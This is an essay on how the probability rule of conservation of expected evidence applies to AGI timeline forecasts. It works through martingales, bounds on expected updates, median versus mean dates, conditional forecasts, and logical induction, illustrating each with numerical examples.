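# What conservation of expected evidence implies for AGI timeline forecasts

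## The rule and the claim that forecasters should update fully now

Conservation of expected evidence is a rule of probability theory. If a person reasons coherently, the probability she gives a claim today equals the average of the probabilities she might give it after seeing more evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Yudkowsky (2007) named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*; it appears in textbooks as the law of total expectation. People who forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work) will arrive often discuss the rule. Their forecasts keep changing, and the rule seems to bear on how they should respond.

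Forecasts have recently moved towards earlier dates. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now thought it likely that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of this happening before 2029. Their group, the AI Futures Project, had already shortened its forecasts twice that year, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and, slightly, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress.

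Some people conclude from this that if forecast dates keep moving earlier, and anyone can see that they will continue to, forecasters should move to the end of the trend today. The AI researcher Connor Leahy tweeted "just update all the way, bro", which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). A milder version of the argument appears in *a visualization of changing agi timelines*, a LessWrong post from spring 2026. Every forecaster charted there who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The writer says that Bayesians (people who revise their probabilities by the rules of conditional probability) shouldn't be able to predict which way they will update, and takes the other forecasters' moves as a reason to update now.

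The rule doesn't support jumping to the end of a trend, except when the forecaster is certain where the trend ends.

### The rule and its proof

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. A full AGI forecast includes a credence, for each date d, that AGI arrives by d. Together, these credences form the forecaster's arrival distribution, F(d). Her median date is the earliest date by which she gives AGI at least a 50% chance. The rule applies to each credence separately, but it does not apply directly to the median date because that is not a probability.

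Take one claim H, say that AGI arrives by the end of 2035, and a result R that may or may not come in. H can be true together with R or true without it, so

$$P(H) = P(H \text{ and } R) + P(H \text{ and not } R)$$

$$P(H) = P(R)\,P(H \mid R) + P(\text{not } R)\,P(H \mid \text{not } R)$$

The second line follows from the first by the definition of conditional probability. Its right-hand side is the average of the two credences the forecaster might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If there are more than two possible results, the sum has more terms but the argument is the same. In general, P(H) = E[P(H given what is learned)], where E is the expected value.

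Suppose she is at 40% on H, and test results for a new model come out next month. She gives a 25% chance to a strong result, which would raise her estimate to 58%, and a 75% chance to a weak one, which would lower it to 34%. The average is 0.25 × 58% + 0.75 × 34% = 40%, which is her current estimate. She therefore has no reason to change it today, even though she thinks there is a 75% chance that she will lower it next month.

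Suppose a strong result would still take her to 58%, but a weak one would leave her at 40%. Her expected later forecast is now 44.5%, which is inconsistent with her current 40%. Either she should be at 44.5% already or weak results should lower her forecast. Yudkowsky gives the example of Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and noticed that their accusers treated both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt. A forecaster who shortens her timeline after an impressive release, and also after a disappointing one because she thinks the labs must be holding something back, is reasoning like the accusers.

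### Zero expected change, and a likely direction

The rule also holds next month and every month after that, so her successive credences in H form a martingale, a sequence of numbers whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's bankroll in a fair game, where "fair" means that the gambler's average gain is zero. A lottery ticket sold at exactly its expected value is a fair bet in this sense, even though it nearly always loses.

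A good reasoner can sometimes predict the direction of her next update. People tend to conclude that she can't because they picture one special martingale, the symmetric random walk, in which every step goes up or down by the same amount with equal chances. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Demski, 2019) puts this mistake first on its list, as the easy one. The mistake is also easy to make. LessWrong's wiki entry on *conservation of expected evidence* states the rule correctly and derives it, but ends by telling readers who anticipate moving in some direction to "just go ahead and update now".

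A forecast with a deadline shows the mistake. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI has a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, where the hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that AGI arrives now, given that it hasn't arrived yet. Because she is sure of the rate, a year without AGI doesn't change her estimate of it. Her current credence that AGI arrives within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39.3%. If it hasn't arrived after a year, nine years remain and her credence falls to 1 − e^(−0.45), or 36.2%. She gives that fall a 95.1% chance. She gives the remaining 4.9% to AGI arriving during the year, which would raise her credence to 100%. The average of the two outcomes is 0.951 × 36.2% + 0.049 × 100% = 39.3%, the same as her current credence.

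| Years without AGI | Chance of getting this far without it | Credence that it arrives before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 39.3% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 36.2% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 33.0% |
| 5 | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| 9 | 63.8% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 60.7% | 0% |

So she thinks there is a 60.7% chance that she will lower her number ten years in a row. An onlooker in year five would see a smooth downward trend and might tell her to go straight to zero. That would be a bad mistake, because the event would still have a 22.1% chance of happening at that point.

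*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who raised the puzzle in terms of markets. A forecast on Metaculus, a site that pools many people's predictions, had fallen almost every day. He reasoned that if a stock did that for twenty days, somebody would bet against it and the pattern would stop. But suppose a contract starts at 39.3 cents and pays 100 cents if AGI arrives before a ten-year deadline. Someone who bets against it for a year has a 95.1% chance of making 3.1 cents and a 4.9% chance of losing 60.7 cents. The expected profit is zero, so nobody can make money from the trend even though everyone can see it.

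How often a coherent forecast changes, and by how much, depends on how the evidence arrives. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa starts a credence in AI catastrophe at 50% and moves it up or down one percentage point at a time, with equal chances, until it reaches 0 or 100%. This takes about 2,500 steps on average, or four to five a week over ten years. A reply in the same thread also starts from 50%, but spreads the risk of catastrophe evenly over the ten years and assumes that no other evidence comes in. In that model, the typical weekly change is about a tenth of a point, and the expected number of weeks with a change above one point is 0.5. Both sequences are martingales. The two sides later agreed that the second model almost never fits a well-informed reasoner, since real forecasters learn things before the event. Actual AGI forecasts should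 therefore move more in both directions than the table shows.

### Random walks and steady trends

Yudkowsky, whose name is associated with the rule, also wrote the best-known statement of the complaint about trends. In a public Facebook post, he wrote that a slightly better Bayesian spends their life watching others slowly update in predictable directions, having jumped to the same view six years earlier so that the rest of their own life can be a "random epistemic walk". He wondered whether Metaculus would be saner if it forecast what its own forecast would be in three years.

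Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replies that coherence fixes only the mean of the later credence, not the rest of its distribution. If that distribution is lopsided, the likely direction of the update is predictable. Deadlines make it lopsided, as described above. Lewis adds that it can also be lopsided without a deadline, because the forecaster already leans one way. His example is the French presidential election of 2022, with Emmanuel Macron as a 60% favourite some months before the vote. A forecaster at 60% thinks Macron will probably win, and if he is going to win, most of the news before the vote should look good for him. Good news might take her to 63% and bad news to 54%, which average to 60% if good news is twice as likely as bad. By election night she will be at 100% with probability 0.6 and at 0% with probability 0.4, so over the whole period,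 too, her credence is more likely to rise than to fall.

The same thing can happen with AGI, where it looks just like the trend that prompts the advice to update fully now. A LessWrong post written against that advice describes someone who expects either an AI catastrophe or, at some random moment, a solution to the problem of making AI safe. Each month without a solution slightly raises her credence in catastrophe, and a proven solution would sharply lower it. In a timeline forecast, an obstacle to AGI can play the same role as the solution. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to AGI by 2040 and 40% to current methods meeting an obstacle that rules it out. If the obstacle exists, it is equally likely to appear in each of the next five years. After one year without it, her credence in AGI by 2040 is 65.2%, then 71.4%, 78.9%, 88.2% and finally 100%. From the start, she gives this unbroken rise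 a 60% chance. After year three, a critic could point to three upward revisions in a row and tell her to move to 100% now. She would be right to refuse, because she still sees a 21.1% chance that the obstacle will appear.

I think Lewis is plainly right about the mathematics, and I doubt Yudkowsky would disagree. Carlsmith points out that the 2007 post doesn't contain the error and that Yudkowsky knows the rule holds only "in expectation". The remark about a "random walk" is false if the term means equal chances of moving up and down. It is true if the term means a martingale, but then a steady trend in someone's forecasts doesn't by itself show that they made a mistake.

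Yudkowsky does have hold of something, though, and the question about Metaculus is a good way to get at it. Ask a forecaster who is at 40% what her credence will be in three years, on average over all the ways things might go. If she says 60%, she has contradicted herself and should change one of the two numbers now. If she says only that it will probably be higher, she may be fine. It depends on what she thinks happens in the remaining cases, and how far she would fall in them. Someone who expects to rise and can describe no development that would lower her number has no answer to the complaint. (Whether a long run of moves in one direction is a sign of sluggish updating is a further question, and one that takes a track record to answer.)

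Lewis's second cause is a tendency with exceptions. Carlsmith gives one, which he credits to Katja Grace. A passenger on a boat heading down a river is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her credence in dying is 8%. She is 80% sure that she will see no sign, which would raise that credence to 10%. She therefore thinks she will probably become more confident of something she considers very unlikely. This is coherent because there is a 20% chance that she will see the sign and her credence will fall to zero.

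### How far a credence can be expected to rise

The waterfall passenger expects to get more worried, but only by two points. The rule does limit such trends. If a forecaster's credence in H is p, then by her own estimate the chance that it ever reaches some higher level q is at most p/q. This is the maximal inequality for martingales, and for credences the proof is short. Consider all the futures in which her credence reaches q. When it first does, she gives H a probability of at least q, so in those futures H turns out true at least a fraction q of the time. Those futures therefore contribute at least q × P(reaching q) to her total probability for H, which is p. Hence q × P(reaching q) ≤ p, and dividing by q gives the bound.

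In Carlsmith's version of the rule, nobody should give more than a 1/x chance to their credence ever growing x-fold, so they can give at most a 50% chance to it ever doubling and at most 10% to it growing tenfold. He applies this to the risk of catastrophe from AI, which many people consider small, and the limit matters most for small probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at 0.00002%, a figure he takes from the philosopher David Thorstad, can give at most a 0.01% chance to ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. Carlsmith also applies the rule to his own estimate. In 2021 he put the risk of such a catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it, a change he should have thought less than 50% likely.

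The limit on how often a small credence may halve is much looser than the limit on doubling. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave the example of a 10% credence with a 60% chance of dropping to 5% and a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%, which average to 10%. Applying the inequality to the claim that H is false shows that the chance of ever dropping from p to q is at most (1 − p)/(1 − q), or 94.7% for a drop from 10% to 5%. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by some early date can therefore be nearly certain that her number will halve at some point, but she can't think it more likely than not that it will double.

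The inequality also shows how large a correction the rule can require of a forecaster whose credence is rising. Suppose she gives 20% to AGI by 2032 but thinks that, on current trends, she has an even chance of being at 80% within two years. The bound allows at most a 25% chance of that rise, so her two estimates are inconsistent. If she stands by the even chance, her present credence must be at least 0.5 × 80 = 40%. If she would be at 10% in the other half of cases, it should be 45%. A critic would then be right to tell her to raise her credence now, but raising it to 80% would overshoot by 35 points.

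## What the rule says about median dates, passing time and conditional forecasts

The arithmetic so far concerns a credence in one fixed claim, such as that AGI arrives by 2035. Forecasters usually publish a date instead, most often a median and sometimes the single most likely year. The rule doesn't hold for either date, so a forecaster can expect her median to move by years without having made a mistake.

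### Which summaries of a forecast obey the rule

The rule applies to expected values. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026), a paper about revising a patient's estimated risk as test results come in, gives the general form, in which a coherent person's expectation of any quantity D is a martingale if that expectation is finite. If D equals 1 when AGI arrives by date d and 0 when it doesn't, its expected value is F(d), so F(d) is a martingale for every fixed d. If D is the arrival date, its expected value is the mean date, so the mean date is a martingale too.

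The mean date often doesn't exist, though. In *Coming soon*, Cook (2026) asks how long a pizza shop with a "Coming Soon" sign will take to open. If there is any chance that the shop never opens, the expected wait is infinite. Likewise, a forecaster who gives even a 1% chance that AGI never arrives has no mean date. She still has a median date if she thinks AGI is more likely than not to arrive eventually.

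The median date need not follow the same rule, because averaging several distributions does not average the dates at which they reach 50%. Statisticians treat the martingale property for probabilities and for quantiles as separate requirements. *Bayesian Quantile Estimation and Regression with Martingale Posteriors* (Fong and Yiu, 2024) describes an earlier method that makes the cumulative probability F(d) a martingale at each point, then introduces a different one that instead makes the estimated quantiles, including the median, martingales.

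Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 45% chance of arriving in 2030, a 10% chance in 2040 and a 45% chance in 2060. Next year a large experiment will look for an obstacle that would rule out 2030. She thinks there is an 85% chance it will find nothing.

| | 2030 | 2040 | 2060 | Median | Mean date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 45% | 10% | 45% | 2040 | 2044.5 |
| No obstacle found (85% chance) | 52.9% | 9.4% | 37.6% | 2030 | 2042.2 |
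| Obstacle found (15% chance) | 0% | 13.3% | 86.7% | 2060 | 2057.3 |
| Average of the two outcomes | 45% | 10% | 45% | 2034.5 | 2044.5 |

A forecaster should expect her future credences, and her future mean date, to equal their present values on average. This doesn't hold for her median date. She can be 85% sure that her median will fall by ten years, to 2030, and expect an average fall of 5.5 years, yet have nothing to correct. To adopt a 2030 median today, she would have to give AGI by 2030 a probability of at least 50%, and her evidence supports only 45%.

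Her median moves this much because she puts so little probability between 2030 and 2060. A rise of 7.9 points in her credence for 2030 is enough to move it by a decade. The same news would barely move the median of someone who had put most of her probability on two or three years. How far a median moves is therefore a poor measure of how much a forecaster has learned.

A forecaster's most likely year can also differ from the average she expects it to have later. Today 2030 and 2060 are tied, so she could name either, but her most likely year after the experiment averages 2034.5. Comparing a forecaster's current answer with the average answer she expects to give later can therefore reveal incoherence in her credences, but not in her median or most likely year.

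Economists face this problem when they test survey forecasts. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, point out that people asked for a single number may give their mean, their median or their most likely value, and that each needs its own test. If the numbers are means, the errors should average zero. If they are medians, the outcome should fall above the forecast as often as below it. When the three economists tested nearly 4,000 forecasts that Americans made of their own income, they could reject rationality if the forecasts were read as means or medians, but not if they were read as most likely values. For the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of economic growth, they could reject it for medians and most likely values, but not for means. A record can therefore look irrational because the reader mistakes one kind of number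 for another.

In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* made a related mistake. It compared the date in AI 2027, a scenario published the previous April by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, with new estimates of the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. The article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess, but it presented the whole difference as a change of mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had explained that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 while the team was writing, and that they kept the story in 2027 partly because that was still his most likely year.

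The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that several outlets had compared an old most likely year with a new model's output at median settings. Some had also mistaken the displayed settings for Kokotajlo's, when they were those of his colleague Eli Lifland, who expected AGI later. The group admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently. The outlets were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had lengthened, since his median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but part of the gap they reported already existed when the scenario came out. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its median usually falls after its most likely year, so comparing an old most likely year with a new median makes a forecast look longer even if the forecaster hasn't changed her mind.

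### How far a median can be expected to fall

The rule does limit medians indirectly. A forecaster's median is d or earlier exactly when F(d) is at least 50%. By the maximal inequality, a credence of F(d) has at most an F(d)/0.5 chance of ever reaching 50%. Hence

$$P(\text{median ever falls to } d \text{ or earlier}) \le 2F(d)$$

Someone who is 90% sure that her median will reach 2030 must already assign at least a 45% probability to AGI by 2030. The forecaster in the table is close to this limit, since she assigns 45% and has an 85% chance of moving her median to 2030 after next year's experiment. If she assigned only 20% to AGI by 2030, she could not coherently put the chance of her median ever reaching 2030 above 40%.

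The chance that her median ever moves to d or earlier is also at least F(d), because if AGI does arrive by d, she will then know the date and her median will be that date. If F(d) is 45%, the chance is between 45% and 90%. The same reasoning limits moves to later dates. Someone who gives 70% to AGI by 2045 can give at most a 60% chance to her median ever moving past 2045.

A forecaster whose median is 2040, and who admits that her median will very probably be 2030 soon, is committed to a substantial credence in AGI by 2030, but not to a 2030 median now. A prediction about medians supports the advice to "update all the way" only to that extent.

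### A year in which AGI does not arrive

Some of the movement in a forecast comes from the calendar. Suppose the forecaster reaches date t without AGI and learns nothing else. For a later date d, her new credence is the probability she gave to arrival between t and d, divided by the probability she gave to getting past t:

$$F(d \mid \text{no AGI by } t) = \frac{F(d) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

If a forecaster's original credence in AGI arriving by date d is F(d), and all she then learns is that it hasn't arrived by an earlier date t, her new credence is (F(d) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)). This is never larger than F(d), because multiplying both by 1 − F(t) gives F(d) − F(t) and F(d) − F(d)F(t), and F(d)F(t) is never larger than F(t). Since her credence in arrival by any fixed date can't rise, her median date can't move earlier. Her new median is the date to which she originally gave a credence of (1 + F(t))/2.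 For example, if she gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by t, her new median is her original 55th percentile.

As time passes without AGI, a forecaster's median date can move later even as the wait until that date gets shorter. Suppose she spreads her probability evenly over 2027 to 2047. At the start of 2027, her median is 2037, ten years away. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2032, her median is 2039.5, only 7.5 years away. She could truthfully say that her timeline has got longer, if she means the date, or shorter, if she means the wait.

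How the remaining wait changes over time depends on the hazard rate. Her hazard rate rises from 5% a year in 2027 to 6.7% in 2032, because she gives each year the same probability and that becomes a larger share of what is left, so her wait gets shorter. If the hazard rate is constant, as it is for a radioactive atom, the wait stays the same, and if it falls, the wait grows. Cook considers all three cases for the pizza shop and thinks he is in the last, since the sign has been up for more than a year and something has evidently gone wrong. An AGI forecaster who is unsure how hard the problem is can have a falling hazard rate for a similar reason, because each year without AGI is some evidence that the problem is hard.

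The table compares three forecasters who all start 2027 with a median of 2037 and reach 2032 without AGI or other news. The forecaster with a falling hazard rate starts at 10% a year and is down to 6.7% by 2032.

| Hazard rate | Median date in 2032 | Years remaining | Credence in AGI by 2037 | Credence in AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (even spread over 2027–2047) | 2039.5 | 7.5 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
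| Constant (6.9% a year) | 2042 | 10 | 29.3% | 50% |
| Falling (10% a year at first) | 2047 | 15 | 25% | 40% |

In 2032 all three think AGI has a little under a 7% chance of arriving in the coming year. They still disagree by a factor of two about how long AGI will take, because they disagree about how that yearly chance will change.

### Fixed dates and rolling windows

The last two columns of the table both start at 50% in 2027, when "by 2037" and "within ten years" mean the same thing. In 2032, "within ten years" means "by 2042". The phrase refers to a new claim with a later deadline each year, and the rule doesn't constrain the change in probability from one claim to the next.

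In 2027, the forecaster with the even spread already knows that her "within ten years" figure will be higher in 2032. It will be 66.7% if AGI hasn't arrived, and if AGI has arrived the question will be settled. Her forecasts are still coherent, though she would contradict herself if she expected the same of her "by 2037" figure.

This is why economists prefer repeated forecasts of one event when they test forecasters. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed checking whether a forecaster's earlier revisions predict her later ones, which they should not if each forecast already used the information in the previous ones. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England study of UK inflation, applies tests of this kind to seven events. Respondents forecast each event about 23 times over two years. The study notes that such tests are not possible with rolling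 data. A series of answers to "will AGI come within ten years?" has the same problem. To make the series usable, somebody would have to take each forecaster's full distribution and read off her probability that AGI arrives by one fixed date.

### Whether selection could produce the shortening

Every AGI forecast available today comes from a world in which AGI has not arrived. The record is missing the futures in which it came early, and their absence might create a false trend.

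Forecasts could show a predictable trend as time passes without AGI, but it would run towards later dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to AGI by 2035 and thinks there is a 3% chance that it arrives within the next year. If it does, her credence will be 100%. For her average credence a year from now to be 40%, it must average (40% − 3%)/0.97, or 38.1%, in the cases where AGI doesn't arrive. That is an average over whatever else she might learn during the year, so evidence for earlier AGI could still leave her above 40%. If the year passes without AGI and she is still at 40%, other evidence has offset the 1.9-point drop due to AGI not arriving that year.

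So the missing early arrivals can't explain why people's dates have moved earlier, and they make the movement slightly more striking. When Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts in November 2026, the months since their previous update had, taken alone, pushed their dates later. This calculation doesn't cover other kinds of selection, such as which forecasters attract attention.

### A fall that is certain to happen

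In 2005 the philosopher Alan Hájek devised a case that looks like a plain violation of the rule. It depends on time passing continuously. A cable installer will come after 8 a.m. and no later than 4 p.m., and every moment in that period is equally likely, so you give 50% to his coming in the morning. However soon after 8 he comes, there will be some moments before that when you are still waiting. At those moments you will have ruled out a small part of the morning and none of the afternoon, so your credence in the morning will be below 50%. You are certain of this in advance, so it seems you should bet on the afternoon now.

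You shouldn't, because the two bets are equally good. Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff (2008), in *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox*, apply the rule at each clock time. There is a 25% chance that he will have come by 10 a.m., in which case your credence that he comes in the morning will be 100%, and a 75% chance that he won't have, in which case it will be one third. The weighted average is 50%, and they show that it is 50% at every other time too.

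Hájek's explanation was that there is no particular time at which you are certain to be below 50%. Kierland and his co-authors think the size of the fall matters more. They argue that if you knew you would be at exactly 40% at some point, you should be at 40% now, even if you didn't know when you would get there. But you aren't sure to reach any particular lower number. The installer might come at one second past eight, when your credence would have fallen by almost nothing, so even a small cut today could turn out to be far too big. The maximal inequality gives the same answer. The chance of ever falling from 50% to 49% is at most 0.50/0.51, or about 98%. Here the chance equals this limit, since you will be at 49% if he hasn't come by about 8:09.

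A forecaster who watches continuously for AGI, and learns nothing else, can likewise be certain that her credence in "by 2035" will at some point be lower than it is now. Pruss (2023), in *Predictability of future credence changes*, proves that someone who updates in separate steps can never be certain of this. If she were, her average credence at the first step where it was lower would have to be below her present credence. But by a standard theorem about martingales, that average must equal her present credence. Forecasters who publish every few months can therefore think a fall overwhelmingly likely, but they can't be sure of one.

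### Forecasts that assume something

Many AGI forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume no deliberate slowdown. If C is the condition and H is the claim that AGI arrives by some date, the published number is P(H given C). The rule applies to this number only if the forecaster also assumes C when estimating how likely each piece of evidence is.

Suppose one of two signals will come in next year, and she thinks them equally likely. After the first, C would have a 90% chance of holding and her conditional forecast would be 60%. After the second, C would have a 10% chance and her conditional forecast would be 20%. Today's conditional forecast is

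$$P(H \mid C) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 56\%$$

A forecaster's published probability, conditional on C, is 56%. Next year it will be either 60% or 20%, depending on which of two signals she sees. She thinks the signals are equally likely, so she expects the number to average 40%, a fall of 16 points. She is still right not to change it now, because if C holds, the signal that leads to 60% is nine times as likely as the other, and the average with those weights is 56%.

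For AGI, the drift more plausibly goes the other way. Alarming progress should raise a forecaster's conditional credence in early AGI and also make a deliberate slowdown more likely. Swapping the two conditional forecasts in the example makes today's figure 24% but leaves the expected later figure at 40%. A coherent forecaster could then expect her conditional timelines to shorten, on average, year after year.

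The effect is small with less extreme numbers. Suppose slow and fast progress are equally likely. Slow progress would leave a 90% chance of no slowdown and a conditional forecast of 50%, while fast progress would leave a 70% chance of no slowdown and a conditional forecast of 70%. Today's conditional forecast is then 58.75%, and the expected later one is 60%. This drift of about one point won't account for medians that move by years. The evidence has to change the chance of a slowdown dramatically to produce a large drift.

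A forecast can also be conditional on the very claim being forecast. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) covers the proof that a coherent person's credence in H is a martingale under her own probabilities but rises on average under the probabilities of someone who takes H to be true. The earlier forecaster, for example, starts at 40% and would move to 58% after a strong test result or 34% after a weak one. If H is true, the chance of a strong result is 36%, rather than her overall 25%, and her average credence after the test is 42.7%. So a friend who agrees with her about the tests, but is already convinced that AGI is coming by that date, will predict that her credence will rise. If he is right about H, he will usually see it rise over enough tests. She will seem to him to update too slowly, even if she handles every result correctly.

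## Forecasters who have not worked through what they already know

The forecasters in the examples so far have been ideal reasoners. Their credences obey the laws of probability, they know everything that follows from what they know, and they are sure that their later selves will respond correctly to whatever they learn. The proof of conservation of expected evidence depends on all three assumptions. Real forecasters don't fully meet them, and some of the changes in their forecast dates come from working out the implications of things they already knew.

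It is a severe demand that a reasoner know everything that follows from what she already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, as it implies every other truth of arithmetic. A claim can't be less probable than something that implies it, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it.

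### When to trust a later self

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a principle about later selves that he first proposed in 1984. According to his reflection principle, if you suppose that you will later give A a credence of x, then on that supposition your credence in A should be x now:

$$P(A \mid p_t(A) = x) = x$$

Here p_t(A) is your credence in A at the later time t. Averaging over the possible values of x gives conservation of expected evidence.

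His example is a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news. According to the forecaster's own manual, every possible set of overnight data will bring that probability below 20% by morning. The evening forecast is defective, since viewers expect it to be the best available estimate of the morning forecast.

Critics responded with examples of people who should not adopt now the opinions they expect to hold later, because they have good reason to distrust their later selves. Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will convince him that steering towards the rocks leads to happiness. Someone who is sure she had a croissant for breakfast today may know that in a year she will have forgotten and will think it unlikely that she had one. A diner halfway through the wine can foresee that by the end of the meal he will be confident he is fit to drive.

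Philosophers disagree about how to handle these cases. Richard Jeffrey wanted to restrict the principle to changes of mind that the person considers reasonable. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, keeps it for learning and other favourable changes, and adds a separate principle for forgetting. Van Fraassen would leave the principle unchanged. He thinks that someone who foresees a bias should commit to correcting for it, and that if the bias is too strong to correct, what she says under its influence doesn't count as her opinion. The practical advice for a forecaster is much the same on all three views. She shouldn't adopt an opinion early if she expects to reach it through a faulty process.

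Social pressure is the most likely bad reason for an AGI forecaster to expect her credence to change. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to AGI by 2035 and is about to join an office where everyone expects it by 2030. She predicts that after a year there she will be at 60%. If she thinks she will move only because she wants to fit in, then learning that she will be at 60% gives her no evidence about AI. Her credence in AGI by 2035, given that she will later be at 60%, is still 40%, so she has no reason to raise it now.

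Colleagues may also have good arguments that she hasn't heard yet. If she expects ten of the twenty points to come from such arguments, she should already be at 50%. The forecaster Matthew Barnett made this kind of adjustment in *Updating my AI timelines*, a 2022 LessWrong post. He had seen almost everyone else move to shorter timelines, and he thought this justified a substantial move of his own "even after adjusting for the bandwagon effect".

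### A model to run tomorrow

A forecaster can also change her mind without hearing from anybody. Suppose she has built a timeline model in a spreadsheet and entered her estimates of how fast computing power will grow, how fast algorithms will improve and how much training AGI will need, but won't run it until tomorrow. Her inputs already determine the output, so she will learn no new fact about the world by running the model. But her credence may change, because she hasn't done the arithmetic yet. Her uncertainty about the output is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows.

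In his post, Barnett describes a model he built of when AI would transform the economy. Its median was 2037, much earlier than his intuition had suggested. He wasn't highly confident in the model, but he trusted it more than his intuition. His final median was 2047, after allowing for regulation, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that the whole approach was wrong. He also wrote that he should perhaps have trusted his earlier model, which had forecast human-level language models by 2030.

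Suppose the forecaster with the spreadsheet is at 40% on AGI by 2035. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the model's output will move her to 50%, and that otherwise she will stay at 40%. Her expected credence tomorrow is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 40% = 47%, which is higher than her credence today. The earlier proof doesn't show that she has broken the rule, because it averaged her credence over the possible results, and here her inputs allow only one. A reasoner who knew all the consequences of her own estimates would give every other output a probability of zero.

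### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues used an imaginary market to describe good reasoning by someone in this position. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credences are the prices, so a credence of 40% means she will buy or sell the share at 40 cents. She revises the prices every day, while a slow deductive process outputs theorems as it proves them.

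A trader in this market is a betting strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently. Each day it takes the prices so far and produces orders to buy and sell. Its running time can grow only polynomially with the number of days (as the square or the cube, say, but not exponentially).

A trader's holdings on a given day have a value under each way of labelling claims true or false that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed floor under any of these labellings, but can rise without limit. For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 by then. From then on, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

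A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can produce one. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing collection of traders into a single trader and searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

A weaker form of conservation of expected evidence then holds. The theorem, called "No Expected Net Update", covers any endless list of claims that a computer can generate efficiently. As the reasoner works down the list, the gap between her credence in each new claim and the credence she expects to have in it later shrinks to zero, even when she changes her mind purely by thinking. If the market instead kept pricing claims at 40 cents while its own forecasts of their later prices averaged 47 cents, a trader could profit from the gap again and again.

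The theorem guarantees nothing about prices on any particular day. "Logical Induction" describes its bounds on the speed of convergence as poor and calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A trader that makes a million dollars from predictable drift and then stops has not exploited the market, because its gains have a limit. If we replaced the first thousand days of prices with nonsense, the sequence would still be a logical inductor. Drift that takes too much computation to detect can last indefinitely. The result supports treating predictable drift as a flaw that good reasoning eventually removes, but a forecaster who has been thinking about AGI for ten years can't infer that she has removed it.

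### Keeping the rule without Bayesian updating

Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism*, named after Jeffrey's philosophy, offers a more direct argument for the forecaster with the spreadsheet. On the orthodox Bayesian view, a rational person changes her credences only by observing something, becoming certain of it and conditioning on it. Jeffrey dropped that requirement and allowed that people may also change their minds for reasons they can't state as observations. Demski's everyday examples include lowering a credence after noticing that one has been overconfident in similar cases.

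Conservation of expected evidence still applies despite this freedom, because breaking it exposes a person to a guaranteed loss. The forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance today and expects to average 47% tomorrow. She buys a ticket from a bookmaker for 47 cents that will pay her one cent for each percentage point of her credence tomorrow. She also sells him a ticket for 40 cents that will pay him $1 if AGI arrives by 2035. She considers both prices fair.

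If the model raises her probability to 50%, the bookmaker owes her 50 cents on the first ticket, and she will pay 50 cents to buy back the second. If she stays at 40%, both payments are 40 cents. The two payments cancel either way, and she has lost 7 cents. The argument works whatever changes her mind, whether a news story, a spreadsheet or an hour's thought.

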